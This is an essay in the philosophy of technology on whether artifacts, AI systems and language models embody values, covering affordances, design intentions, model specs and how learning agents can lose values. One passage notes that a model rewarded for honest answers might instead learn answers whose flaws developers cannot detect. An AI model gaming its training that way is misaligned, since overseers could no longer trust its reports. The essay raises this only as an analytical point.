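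Klenk answers by grading affordances. Enabling people to kill easily in all weathers is different from enabling them to kill with difficulty on sunny days. He proposes asking how many people the artifact would enable to do the thing, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances would be. As a means of killing, a spoon scores so low that it has little or no negative value. Klenk applies the same idea to an AK-47 adrift in outer space, an example that Martin Peterson put to him. The rifle would still afford killing, but outer space is not a normal place to use one, so it has probably lost its negative value.

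The spoon is an easy case because it is such a poor weapon. A bread knife is a harder case because most adults could try to kill someone with it in an ordinary kitchen and have a fair chance of succeeding. Klenk could reasonably accept that a bread knife has some negative value, along with the much greater value of enabling people to prepare food.

Alternatively, Klenk could say that killing is not a normal use of a knife, but then he has to explain what "normal" means. If it means what knives are for, he is relying on the designers' purposes again. If it means what people mostly do with an artifact, he may judge the AK-47 too leniently, because most rifles spend most of their time in storage. Critics have made a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose rarest use matters most to how we judge them. They also object that what is normal varies with time and place, so an artifact's value would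 vary too.

Klenk admits there is little hope of defining normality or relevance without value judgements. He thinks a tacit understanding based on practical interests may be enough. That may well be true for spoons, but people disagree most about a technology's value when they also disagree about which of its uses are normal.

### The force of an affordance

Klenk's definition covers what people can do with an artifact if they want to. But technologies also influence what people want, or what they do without thinking. Tollon therefore proposes two additions, based on work by the philosopher Roy Dings.

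Some affordances are more meaningful to a person than others. A forest path may be only a way out of the woods for one walker but the way home for another. A cardboard box on the street affords picking up, but for someone who cares about waste it also affords recycling. Each object offers everyone the same possibilities, but people's histories and concerns affect which ones they notice and act on.

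Tollon also adds that affordances differ in *force*, meaning how strongly they invite or demand an action. Tollon's example is pensions in the United Kingdom, where participation among eligible private sector workers rose by 37% when employers began to enroll them automatically and let them opt out. Workers could join or stay out under either arrangement, so both gave them the same abilities. Klenk's definition would therefore not distinguish the two arrangements, while Tollon's version distinguishes them by their force.

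The concept of force is less helpful with weapons. Tollon holds that an AK-47 invites lethal force more strongly than a small handgun does because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun's makers may have had only self-defense in mind. This explanation relies on the designers' intentions, which Klenk wanted to do without. Tollon could appeal to the rifle's range and rate of fire instead, but then it would be less clear that the rifle *invites* people to kill rather than just making killing easier for those who have already decided to.

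More recent writers have used affordances for other purposes. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) applies Klenk's idea to generative AI and recommends it because it explains how technologies can matter morally without having intentions or moral beliefs. This is an advantage over theories that treat artifacts as agents, but not over van de Poel and Kroes's account, which attributes intentions only to people. In *Design's Ontology*, Gal (2025) uses affordances to oppose theories that understand design through function or intention. But Gal's view is about what design is, and one could accept it and still think that intentions matter to an artifact's moral value.

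### Redesign by users

Van de Poel responded to Klenk in the 2020 paper where he extended his account to AI. He kept the condition about intentions because without it a bread knife, for example, would embody killing. But he accepted that an artifact can acquire new values after it is made, provided somebody redesigns it.

Vermaas and Houkes distinguish three kinds of use. *Passive* users follow the designers' use plan. *Idiosyncratic* users depart from it for their own purposes but don't pass their method on. *Innovative* users develop a new plan and share it with others. Van de Poel counts innovative use as redesign, even if nobody physically alters the object, because he regards an artifact as a physical structure combined with a use plan. Someone who plays a sermon on a cassette player at home may be an idiosyncratic user. A preacher who distributes tapes and teaches a congregation how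 to use them has given the player a new use plan, and so perhaps a new value.

This answers Klenk's complaint that an artifact's value can only disappear. It also means that two physically identical objects can embody different values if their use plans differ, which van de Poel accepts. But it does not resolve the case of the two identical car hoods, because their use plans are the same.

It may also let artifacts acquire new values too easily. If a gang circulated a leaflet on how to fight with bread knives, this would be a new use plan, and bread knives might start to embody killing after all. Van de Poel could reply that a knife embodies killing only in combination with the gang's plan, not the baker's. But the same knife could be combined with either plan, so there would be no single answer to whether the knife itself embodies killing. Conversely, if thousands of people independently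 discovered the same new use for a bread knife and told nobody, the knife would not acquire a new value, however much good or harm they did with it.

Heyndels avoids the problem of the leaflet by considering what most users do. He distinguishes an artifact's originally intended function from its intended use function, the purpose that later users have for it. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to kill people, but its usefulness for killing helps explain why it continued to exist. Heyndels thinks an artifact can come to embody a different value if its original purpose was good but most of its later uses are bad. On this view, one gang would not change the value of bread knives in general. But counting uses conflicts with Franssen's judgement that the moral status of the guns police carry should not depend on how many criminals use guns.

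Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, complains that philosophers concentrate on design and neglect the maintenance that keeps technology working. Maintenance can preserve or change an artifact's values. In Steinert's example, designers built a social media platform to keep users engaged, and it has contributed to addiction, polarization and disinformation. If its maintainers reduce the number of notifications, the platform may become better suited to healthy social interaction.

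Steinert explains this change in terms of affordances, but it also fits van de Poel's account, because the maintainers changed the notifications for the sake of a value. The example is evidence that the original designers alone don't determine which values an artifact embodies, but not that an artifact can acquire a value without anyone intending it to.

### The recommender system

Van de Poel acknowledges that unintended harm is the hardest case for his account. His example is a recommender system, software that chooses what to show each user. Its designers want to serve their customers, but it systematically contributes to filter bubbles and echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views like their own. This promotes untruth and a lack of respect. Nobody designed the system to do this, so on van de Poel's account it does not embody these disvalues. He admits that this conclusion might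 seem mistaken.

Van de Poel replies that such a system fails to embody certain positive values. When harm occurs systematically, he adds, designers eventually acquire a duty to redesign the system, and users may acquire one too. He cites Winner's remark that unintended consequences are often "not not intended", meaning that nobody took the trouble to rule them out. Once people know about the harm, they have to design for the opposite value, because not intending the harm is no longer enough.

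This is good advice for designers, but not an adequate evaluation of the system. A bread knife also fails to embody truth, and nobody has a duty to redesign it for that reason. The recommender system is different because it spreads untruth. It does so even when people use it properly, so the reason to disapprove of it doesn't come from misuse, bad luck or the designers' motives. By van de Poel's own standards, this looks like the right kind of reason for attributing a disvalue to the system, except that the designers didn't intend it to spread untruth.

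Suppose the company learns about the harm and leaves the system alone because it is profitable. The company now foresees the harm but still does not aim at it. If foresight is not enough for a system to embody a disvalue, this one never will, however long the company tolerates the damage. But if it is enough, the system acquires a disvalue when the managers read a report, even though the software and its effects stay the same. It seems better to say that the system was already bad and that the report changed what the managers are responsible for.

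We can also account for the bread knife without accepting van de Poel's conclusion. A bread knife kills only when someone misuses it, whereas the recommender system spreads untruth even when people use it properly. We could therefore let designers' intentions help determine what counts as proper use, but judge an artifact by what it systematically does in that use, whether or not anyone intended the effect. On this view, the bread knife would not embody killing, the recommender system would embody untruth, and both car hoods would embody safety.

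This compromise has a drawback, because proper use can have many side effects. Heyndels, who also allows unintended harm to count, notes that even a water bottle contributes in some small way to its owner's family, sports club and employer, and to the global economy. We would still have to decide which effects are large and systematic enough to matter, but that is more manageable than considering everything an artifact could enable anyone to do.

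People who dislike the compromise can still criticize the system. Costa and Andrade hold that we can judge artifacts morally without finding values in them. They object to benches with dividers that keep homeless people from lying down, even if the designer only thought the dividers looked attractive. Van de Poel could likewise object to the recommender system regardless of what its designers intended. The condition about intentions would then determine whether designers had succeeded in putting a value into a product, but not whether the product was good or bad.

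Klenk's account has some difficulty with unintended harm. He defines an affordance by what people can achieve if they aim to, but users of a recommender system don't usually aim to build an echo chamber. Tollon's idea of force handles this case better. A similar problem arises if builders misread a drawing and make an overpass too low for buses. Klenk's definition covers abilities that artifacts give people, but this overpass takes one away. He could extend the definition to cover lost abilities, which would give him a clear reason to call the overpass bad.

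Klenk says that his account is compatible with the intentional history account, since intentions and affordances might both give artifacts value. But if intentions are necessary, as van de Poel held in 2020, the two accounts lead to different verdicts:

| Case | Van de Poel (2020): intentions are necessary | Klenk: affordances are enough |
|---|---|---|
| A dike holds back the sea | Embodies safety, because engineers designed it for safety and it works | Embodies safety, because it enables people to live safely behind it |
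| A bread knife could kill someone | Does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that | May embody killing to some degree, depending on which uses are normal |
| A badly made pacemaker endangers its wearer | Does not embody well-being, because it cannot further it | Does not embody well-being, because it does not enable the wearer to live a healthier life |
| A recommender system unintentionally spreads untruth | Embodies no disvalue, but fails to embody a positive value; people have a duty to redesign it | Embodies a disvalue if it enables people to spread falsehoods; unclear if no user aims at the harm |
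| An overpass is too low for buses by accident | Embodies no disvalue; people acquire a duty to redesign it if it systematically excludes bus passengers | Embodies a disvalue if taking away an ability counts |

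## How an AI system can embody a value

Whether a recommender system spreads untruth depends on its software, but also on what people post, what the company's moderators take down and what the law requires of them. In 2020, Van de Poel allowed for this by extending the definition of embodied value from single artifacts to whole AI systems. He wanted to know how to check whether such a system respects the values that official bodies had begun to ask for. In 2019, for example, a European Union expert group named four principles for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

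### Five components

Van de Poel treats an AI system as a sociotechnical system, meaning one that depends on artifacts, people and social rules to work. A railway, for instance, needs trains, drivers and a rule about stopping at red signals. He calls such rules *institutions*, a term that here does not mean organizations such as banks.

AI systems have two further components. *Artificial agents* are computer or robot systems that act autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adapt. *Technical norms* are rules in a system's code that regulate what its artificial agents do.

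Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. If we fill in some details, the example has all five components:

- technical artifacts, such as the computers that store people's claims;
- people, including claimants, civil servants, politicians and engineers;
- institutions, such as welfare law, the agency's internal rules and the right to appeal;
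- an artificial agent, namely the algorithm, assuming that it adjusts itself as new cases come in;
- technical norms, such as a rule in the code that the algorithm may flag a claim but not stop a payment.

Kudina and van de Poel use the example to criticize talk of "fair algorithms". Researchers have proposed several mathematical tests of fairness that conflict with one another, so someone has to decide which errors matter most in this setting and who most needs protection from them. Even an algorithm that passes the right test may be part of an unfair system. Officials may be unable to depart from its advice, or their managers may care more about catching fraud than about avoiding false accusations. Claimants may have no chance to object.

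Van de Poel distinguishes algorithms from other artifacts because algorithms can change their own behavior. Older sociotechnical systems also learn, but only through the people in them, who might raise a dike after a flood. He separates artificial agents from people too, because he thinks these agents lack intentions and moral agency. Without this distinction, he argues, we could not make sense of a value like respect for *human* autonomy.

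Technical norms, unlike institutions, work by physical causes. A line of code that caps a robot's speed works whatever anyone expects, whereas a legal speed limit works because drivers understand it, expect others to keep to it and may fear a fine.

### What it means for each component

An institution, such as a traffic rule, embodies a value if people designed it for that value and, because of this, the value comes about when everyone concerned follows the rule in suitable conditions. Van de Poel's example is the Dutch rule that cars must drive on the right, which embodies traffic safety. Driving on the left would be just as safe if everyone did it. A rule can still embody a value when hardly anyone follows it, but it won't bring that value about.

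Van de Poel uses "designed" loosely here. He says that a custom of greeting one's neighbors embodies politeness because people typically create such customs, explicitly or implicitly, for the sake of politeness. But many customs have no identifiable designer, and Kudina and van de Poel write that institutions typically emerge from past interactions. If a custom can count as designed for politeness, the condition about designers' intentions is easier to meet than the examples of dikes and pacemakers suggested.

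Van de Poel is stricter about technical norms. The system's *human* designers must have designed the norm for the value, and carrying it out within the system must further that value. Suppose engineers program warehouse robots to stop whenever a person comes within two meters. If this prevents injuries, the norm embodies safety. Suppose the robots also learn by themselves to keep to one side of each aisle. Even if this prevents injuries, the rule does not embody safety unless somebody later adopts it for that purpose, because no human designed it.

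An artificial agent embodies a value under the same two conditions as an artifact. Unlike a speed bump, however, a driving program designed to protect pedestrians might learn that children have started using a new playground and slow down there. This ability to adapt can help the program further safety in places its designers never considered, but it might also lead the program to stop furthering safety.

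People have values and can teach them to one another, but van de Poel thinks it is a category mistake to say that people *embody* values, because people are not designed. People also don't have to share the values of a system they work in. An official who cares little about fairness may still follow a fair procedure, and one who cares a lot about it may notice the procedure failing and try to change it. Van de Poel therefore sees people as both a risk to a system's values and a means of rescuing them when something unexpected happens.

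This argument depends on design and not on minds, so if someone built a machine with intentions and moral agency, it might have values of its own and also embody the values its makers designed into it.

### Two definitions for a whole system

Van de Poel offers a strict and a relaxed definition of what it is for a whole system to embody a value V.

- **Strict:** people designed the system as a whole for V and, because of this, V comes about when the people and artificial agents in it follow the relevant institutions, use plans and technical norms.
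- **Relaxed:** V comes about when they follow those rules, because of the components that people designed for V.

Neither definition requires every component to embody V. But few systems meet the strict definition, because few have a designer. Engineers can design a train from scratch, but a railway grows over many decades from what was there before.

The same is true of a hypothetical welfare agency. Parliament passed the benefits law long ago to relieve poverty, and the agency later bought its algorithm to save money. The algorithm wrongly accuses many people. Kudina and van de Poel describe a similar case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax agency's AI system wrongly put many citizens into high-risk categories. The welfare agency then makes three changes for the sake of fairness. Engineers adjust the algorithm so that it wrongly flags all groups at the same rate. They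 also add a technical norm that prevents it from stopping payments. Finally, a new internal rule requires an official to hear the claimant before making any accusation.

Under the strict definition, this system does not embody fairness, however well it now treats people, because nobody designed the whole of it for fairness. Under the relaxed definition it does, provided that when everyone follows the rules, claimants get fair decisions *because of* the three changes. If false accusations fell only because the agency had too few staff to pursue the flagged cases, the system would not embody fairness under either definition. The same would be true if the engineers made only the first change and officials still had to accept whatever the algorithm recommended.

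The relaxed definition is much more useful because it lets people put a value into an existing system by redesigning part of it. Van de Poel thinks institutions and technical norms are often the best parts to change, because they regulate the other components. In his view, researchers had concentrated too much on building ethics into the agents themselves.

But the relaxed definition has the same weakness as in the case of the power saw with the unrealistic manual, because it depends on what would happen if everyone followed the rules. If officials have five minutes for each case, a rule that they must hear every claimant may seem excellent but achieve nothing. It would be better to count only rules that people can realistically follow.

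The definition also does not specify how much fairness is enough, so somebody has to set that standard. Suppose that hearings correct half of the algorithm's false accusations. The system is then fairer than it would be without hearings, but it may be less fair than it was before the agency bought the algorithm. Van de Poel writes that the value must be "realized" when people follow the rules, which suggests that being fairer than a worse alternative is not enough.

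### Which agents embody values

To sort artificial agents, van de Poel uses a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006:

| Moor's type | Example | Does it embody values? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent: affects people in ways that matter morally | A navigation program that happens to send heavy traffic past a school | No, because nobody designed it for these effects |
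| Implicit ethical agent: people programmed it to behave according to certain values | An autopilot with built-in safety limits | Yes, if it furthers those values in proper use |
| Explicit ethical agent: represents moral categories and reasons about them | A care robot that weighs a patient's privacy against the risk of a fall | It depends on how people built it |
| Full ethical agent: also has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human being | People have values instead; van de Poel doubted that anyone could build a machine of this type |

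Designers can build an explicit ethical agent *top-down*, by programming an ethical theory or a set of values into it, or *bottom-up*, by having it learn values from its surroundings. A top-down agent typically embodies some values from the start. Van de Poel holds that a bottom-up agent initially embodies none, and that it may learn disvalues as easily as values.

Representing a value is therefore different from embodying it. A dike embodies safety but doesn't represent anything. A program that can explain every mathematical test of fairness represents fairness, but it doesn't embody fairness if it recommends unfair decisions.

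The contrast between top-down and bottom-up approaches leaves out hybrids of the two. For example, designers who want a robot to be gentle might let it learn only from gentle people. The robot acquires its gentleness from its surroundings, but the designers chose those surroundings for that purpose. Van de Poel mentioned hybrids only in passing, but they have since become the usual way to build the best-known AI systems.

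### Language models and written principles

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from human writing. This stage is bottom-up, and the writing contains cruelty and lies as well as kindness and honesty. Developers then train the model further to behave as they want, and many now publish a description of the intended behavior. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies around the world have begun publishing these descriptions.

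Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and gives it a crucial role in training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to generate synthetic training data and to rank possible responses. The constitution relies mostly on principles and reasoning, but it also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

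OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes them as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

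OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that the company does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. A model could still embody a value without pursuing it, as a dike does.

The five components also help classify the documents themselves. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and wrote it mainly for people, including the employees who train and test the models. It therefore works largely as an institution. The trained model is an artificial agent, and a separate program that blocks certain outputs would apply a technical norm. OpenAI adds that the product people use includes more than the model, such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. A product could therefore embody a value that the model alone does not.

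Language models fit Moor's description of explicit ethical agents fairly well, because they can represent moral considerations and reason about them in ordinary language. Developers now rely on models to notice what matters morally in situations that no rule mentions, although van de Poel could reasonably write in 2020 that nobody could yet give a machine anything like ethical sensitivity. For example, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI points out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, and asks the model to raise such considerations when appropriate. The definition of embodied value does not depend on whether a model has intentions or consciousness.

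### Is training a kind of design?

Under van de Poel's definition, a language model can embody honesty only if training it towards honesty counts as *designing* it for honesty. If training doesn't count as design, language models embody no values on his account, however well they behave.

There is a good case that training a model can count as designing it for a value. Van de Poel and Kroes said in 2014 that designers must try to make a thing able to further the value, but need no particular method. A company that writes down what it means by honesty, ranks a model's answers accordingly, tests the result and trains the model again is plainly trying to do this. It has probably thought about the value more explicitly than most people who build dikes. If people can implicitly design a greeting custom for politeness, it would be strange to deny that a company can design a model for a value it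 has described in a long public document.

Van de Poel and Kroes's definition refers to an artifact's *designed properties*. A designed property of a language model could be a tendency, such as the tendency to admit uncertainty, even if nobody can say which of the model's numerical settings produce it. One could object that nobody designed this tendency, because it results from a vast number of settings that no engineer chose one by one, whereas engineers can point to the height of a dike on a drawing. But people often design things without specifying their inner structure. Smiths hardened steel by heating and quenching it for centuries before anyone knew what happened to its crystals, and they still designed swords to keep an edge.

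One difficulty for this reply is that we have to infer a tendency from behavior, and different tendencies can produce the same behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. If developers reward a model for honest answers, for example, it might learn to give answers in which they can't find a mistake. This is a reason to doubt that the design succeeded, but not to doubt that what the developers did was design. The people who made the faulty pacemaker also designed it for the patient's well-being.

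A more troubling objection concerns the word "because". Suppose a model refuses to help someone torment a classmate, and would have refused even without the developers' later training, because so much of the text it learned from condemns bullying. The developers wanted the model to be kind, and it is, but their efforts don't explain its kindness. The car with the thin metal hood raised the same problem. If the developers had selected the text for its kindness, they could claim some credit. If they just gathered as much text as they could, they designed the model to predict text, and its kindness is a lucky by-product. The same model might therefore embody a value that its developers trained into it and display another value without embodying it.

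Training a model differs in purpose from bringing up a child, though the methods may be similar. Anthropic's language invites the comparison, since the company writes of Claude's character and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" that people normally reserve for human beings. Van de Poel accepts that parents can instill honesty in their children without designing them. But parents don't make a child to perform a function for customers, whereas a company makes a model for people to use and tells them how to use it, so the model has a function and a use plan, as other artifacts do. Someone who believes that models have interests of their own may find this reply too quick, but a model could have values of its own and still have values that its makers designed into it.

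A further complication is that AI models are involved as well as people. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) name "several Claude models" as co-authors of the constitution's January version. Van de Poel (2020) argued that artificial agents cannot embed values in anything because they have no intentions. If he was right, the models' contributions count as design only because people at Anthropic adopted them. This explanation works for a document that people read and approve, but less well for large amounts of synthetic training data, where a model might introduce a slant that nobody wanted or noticed.

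On balance, training a model towards a value seems to be a way of designing it for that value, while training it on unselected text does not. But to tell which values a particular model was designed for, we need to know what its developers were aiming for when they trained it. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. So OpenAI did not necessarily design the models people were already using in October 2026 for that month's five values.

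Klenk worried that outsiders often can't find out what designers intended. Public documents help, since a dated statement of intentions is the sort of record he found useful, but they have to be readable. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic considers the constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a more suitable version for them.

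Knowing the intention shows only whether the first condition is met. For the second, OpenAI has tested how often its models comply with the Model Spec and reports rates from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. These rates are averages over many kinds of behavior, including tone. A model that got the tone right 89% of the time might be pleasant to use, but one that refused to help build weapons only 89% of the time would not embody safety.

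The tests also have to allow for what users may change. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction. Someone who asks for a one-sided speech to practice for a debate is using the model properly, so the speech is not evidence that the model fails to embody truthfulness. The relevant circumstances are those in which nobody has asked the model for something other than the truth.

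Even a perfect score would not show that the "because" condition is met, since the model might have behaved just as well without being trained towards the value. Testing this requires comparing the model with a version that learned from the same text but did not get that later training. The developers can make this comparison, but someone with access only to the finished product cannot.

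## How a learning system can lose a value it was designed for

Unlike a dike, which changes little in the month after an inspection, an artificial agent that keeps learning may change in ways that matter, so a test of its honesty or fairness can go out of date even if nobody touches the agent. In 2020, van de Poel called the loss that can result *disembodying* a value. An artificial agent disembodies a value it used to embody by adapting until it is no longer conducive to that value in normal circumstances. An agent is conducive to a value if it can further that value when people use it properly.

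An agent can disembody fairness only if it embodied fairness before. The change has to come from the agent's own adaptation, not from somebody rewriting its code. It also has to affect what the agent can do in normal circumstances, so one unfair decision isn't enough, just as one accident doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe. But the change doesn't have to harm anyone. An agent that has learned to make unfair decisions has disembodied fairness even while nobody is using it.

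### The argument

We can set out van de Poel's reasoning as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system embodies V only if it is conducive to V.
2. An artificial agent can change its own behavior after its designers have finished their work.
3. The fact that people designed an agent for V does not guarantee that its changed behavior will still be conducive to V.
4. So an agent that embodies V can stop embodying it through its own adaptation.

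The first premise comes from the 2020 definition, which makes conduciveness a necessary condition for embodying a value. Someone who thinks history alone determines an artifact's values could reject this premise, but would then have to say that a pacemaker embodies well-being no matter how many patients it kills.

The second premise is about how an artificial agent differs from a dike. Van de Poel's *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023) explains that such an agent can pick up signals from its surroundings and adjust itself in response, without human interference.

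The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Designers' purposes can affect an agent's later behavior only through what the designers built, such as limits in the code or the signal the agent learns from. If that signal measures profit, the agent will learn whatever increases profit, whether or not it is fair.

Van de Poel argues that careless design is only one cause of unintended consequences. Designers may also lack knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may be indeterminate because it depends on future events and choices. He thinks these last two causes affect AI systems more than older technology. He admits that an agent's future may be unknown rather than indeterminate, but adds that if designers could predict what an agent would learn, they would not need to build one that learns.

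This last remark is right, but designers may still be able to guarantee some things. The programmers of a chess program can't predict its moves, but they can make sure that all of them are legal. Similar guarantees may be possible for some values. The argument therefore shows that an agent *can* lose a value by learning, but not that every learning agent will, or how often this happens.

### Which agents are most at risk

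Adaptation can also help an agent further a value in unfamiliar conditions, so van de Poel does not regard it as bad in itself. A designer who forbids all learning to protect a value may still lose it, because the system cannot adapt to such conditions.

The risk also depends on how the agent was built. On van de Poel's account, a bottom-up agent embodies no values at first, so it has none to lose until someone designs one into it. Moor's implicit ethical agents embody values but can lose them as they learn. In 2020, van de Poel suggested that agents that represent values explicitly might be better protected, because it seemed easier to design them so that learning would not remove a value, and because they might be able to work out what the value requires in unfamiliar situations.

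There is some evidence that explicit representations improve behavior. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) discusses two ways to give an agent a model of morality, artificial conscience and ethical prompting, and presents results from text-based games in which agents with such a model behaved more ethically than agents without one. But these results compare different agents, not the same agent before and after further learning. An agent might behave better because of its model and still gradually learn to ignore it.

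Explicit values also have drawbacks. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that people who write explicit rules must decide in advance which value takes priority when values conflict, and that such rules become harder to maintain as systems grow more complex or values evolve. A rule that learning can't alter will survive, but it may fit new situations badly. Letting the agent revise the rule may improve the fit, but the agent may also make the rule worse.

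By 2023, van de Poel had become more skeptical of building moral reasoning into machines. He argued that nobody was close to creating artificial moral intelligence, and that trying to would make systems more complex and more tightly coupled, which tends to produce more unintended consequences. Language models can now discuss moral considerations in some detail, which weakens his first argument, but the argument about complexity doesn't depend on how good the models are.

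### A loan-screening agent

An agent could disembody a value without malice or a hardware fault. In an invented example, a bank uses an agent to screen loan applications from two districts, Northside and Southside. The designers want it to treat people fairly, so they specify that approval rates for applicants with similar incomes and debts may differ by at most five percentage points between the districts.

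An early version approves 60% of such applicants in Northside and 48% in Southside. The designers remove the inputs that reveal where people live and retrain the agent. The version they release approves 60% and 57%, a gap of three points. The gap is within the limit because the designers removed those inputs for the sake of fairness, so the agent embodies fair treatment, at least as the bank defines it.

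The agent then keeps learning from repayments. In the first few months, several Southside borrowers who are paid weekly fall behind. This is bad luck, since weekly-paid people are just as likely to repay as others with the same income and debts. The agent nevertheless starts giving lower scores to weekly-paid applicants, who are common in Southside. It gets no repayment records from people it rejects, so as it approves fewer of these applicants, it receives fewer of the records that could correct its mistake.

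After a year, the agent approves 61% of applicants in Northside and 50% in Southside, and the gap stays at about eleven points from month to month. Nobody has changed the code, the staff have followed the instructions, and the applicants are similar to earlier ones. The agent has disembodied fair treatment. The bank may see nothing wrong, because its borrowers default no more often than before.

The agent's ability to further fair treatment declines gradually as the gap grows, so little changes between 4.9 points and 5.1. The bank's limit only marks the point at which the bank considers the remaining ability too small. Because Van de Poel's definition makes disembodying all or nothing, it is more informative to also report the size of the gap.

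Small changes to the story lead to different verdicts:

| What happens | Does the agent disembody fair treatment? | Does it embody fair treatment afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| It learns from repayments until the gap is eleven points | Yes | No |
| It has stopped learning, but a new kind of applicant pushes the gap to eleven points | No, because it has not adapted | No, if such applicants are now part of normal circumstances |
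| The vendor retrains it, and the gap grows to eleven points | No, because people changed it | No |
| Staff enter false incomes for Southside applicants | No, because the agent has not changed | Yes, because it would treat them fairly if the staff used it properly |
| It disembodies fair treatment, then learns something else that happens to close the gap | Yes, the first time it changes | Not until somebody adopts the change for the sake of fairness |

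An agent can lose an embodied value without disembodying it. Suppose many people in Southside start to earn their living from short delivery jobs, and the agent can't assess their irregular incomes. The agent then loses the value because circumstances have changed, much as a dike becomes too low when the sea rises. Rejected applicants have no reason to care whether the agent lost the value this way or by disembodying it.

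Retraining by the vendor is a form of maintenance. Steinert describes how people who maintain an algorithm could make it more just by changing only the components that produce biased results. Maintenance can also make an algorithm less just. If the vendor's engineers still want the agent to be fair but fail to make it so, they resemble the designers of the bad pacemaker. If they have dropped fairness to reduce defaults, they no longer intend the value.

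However, the line between retraining and self-adaptation is not always clear. The vendor's computers might retrain the agent every night on the day's repayments, with no employee looking at the result. Somebody set up the schedule, but nobody decides on any particular change, so it seems more natural to say that the system adapts itself.

Van de Poel's wording makes the line even less clear. His 2020 definition concerns artificial agents, but in 2023 he restated it for AI *systems*, which on his account can include the people who operate and redesign them. If the vendor's engineers are part of the bank's lending system, then the system adapts itself when they retrain the agent. It would be clearer to say whether the agent or the whole system has lost the value before asking whether it adapted itself. This matters for language models because companies often change them by training and releasing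 a new version.

Misuse can also lead to disembodying. If the agent learns from the false incomes that staff entered, it may start to treat Southside applicants unfairly even when someone enters their details correctly. The staff's dishonesty is then the cause, but the agent itself has changed, and it will remain unfair after the bank fires them.

If the gap closes by chance, the agent becomes conducive to fair treatment again but doesn't embody it. The definition of embodied value requires the agent to be conducive to fair treatment because people designed it to be, and here their work doesn't explain the recovery. The designers could instead have made the agent approve a few doubtful applicants at random, so that it could discover and correct its mistakes about them. If this closed the gap, the agent would embody fair treatment again, because its design would explain the recovery.

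### Wear, poor design and changes in society's values

Steinert notes that technical components inevitably break down or wear out, and that people preserve an artifact's embodied value if they keep its function stable. When an ordinary artifact loses a value through wear, it usually gets worse at its function too. A life jacket whose foam has rotted no longer floats or keeps anyone safe. An agent, however, can lose a value while getting better at its function. If weekly-paid people did default slightly more often, the loan agent would predict repayments more accurately as it became less fair. A check on whether the agent still does its job would then not detect the loss.

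Poor initial design differs from losing a value because the agent never had the value. If the gap had been eleven points from the start, the agent would not have embodied fair treatment. Poor design is easy to mistake for a lost value, since designers may have tested the agent on applicants who were unusually easy to assess. A bank that had kept a copy of the original agent could check by giving both versions the same applications. If only the current version produces the large gap, learning caused it. If both do, either the original design was flawed or the applicants have changed.

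Society's values can also change while an artifact stays the same. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of energy technology, where sustainability became a core value only with the energy transition. A coal plant from the 1950s fails to embody sustainability, but it has not disembodied that value, because nobody designed the plant for it.

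Van Der Weij and colleagues distinguish five kinds of value change. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did. An existing value can become relevant to a technology, as health did for wind turbines after studies linked their noise to health problems in people living nearby. Priorities can shift, as when car designers began to pay more attention to pedestrians and cyclists, not only the people inside the car. None of these three changes removes a value that an artifact already embodies, so a wind turbine still embodies sustainability even if its noise keeps people nearby awake.

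The other two kinds look more like disembodying, because they affect what a value requires. People may come to understand a value differently. Privacy, for example, is now less about having a room of one's own and more about personal data. Or they may keep the same understanding but translate it into new requirements, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages for the sake of animal welfare.

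Suppose the loan agent never changes and keeps the gap at three points among applicants with similar incomes and debts. The public then comes to think that fairness requires equal approval rates for the two districts as a whole, because Southside's low incomes result from injustice. The agent has not disembodied any value, because it has not adapted. Whether it still embodies fairness depends on the conception of fairness, so we should specify which one we mean.

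An agent that learned to satisfy the new conception of fairness might exceed the bank's original limit. It would then no longer embody fairness by the old standard, even though it would have improved by the new one. This is one reason van de Poel does not include fairness among the values he thinks designers should make unchangeable.

### Normal circumstances

An agent disembodies a value only if it is no longer conducive to that value in normal circumstances. We can usually tell which circumstances are normal for a speed bump, because people decide where to put it. But artificial agents, as van de Poel defines them, act on their environment, and this can change which circumstances are normal.

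Suppose Southside residents who are paid weekly hear that the bank turns down people like them, and they stop applying. Most of the remaining Southside applicants get a monthly salary, and the agent treats them like anyone else, so the gap shrinks to four points. If "normal circumstances" means the applications that the bank now usually receives, the agent is conducive to fair treatment again because it drove away the people it treated unfairly.

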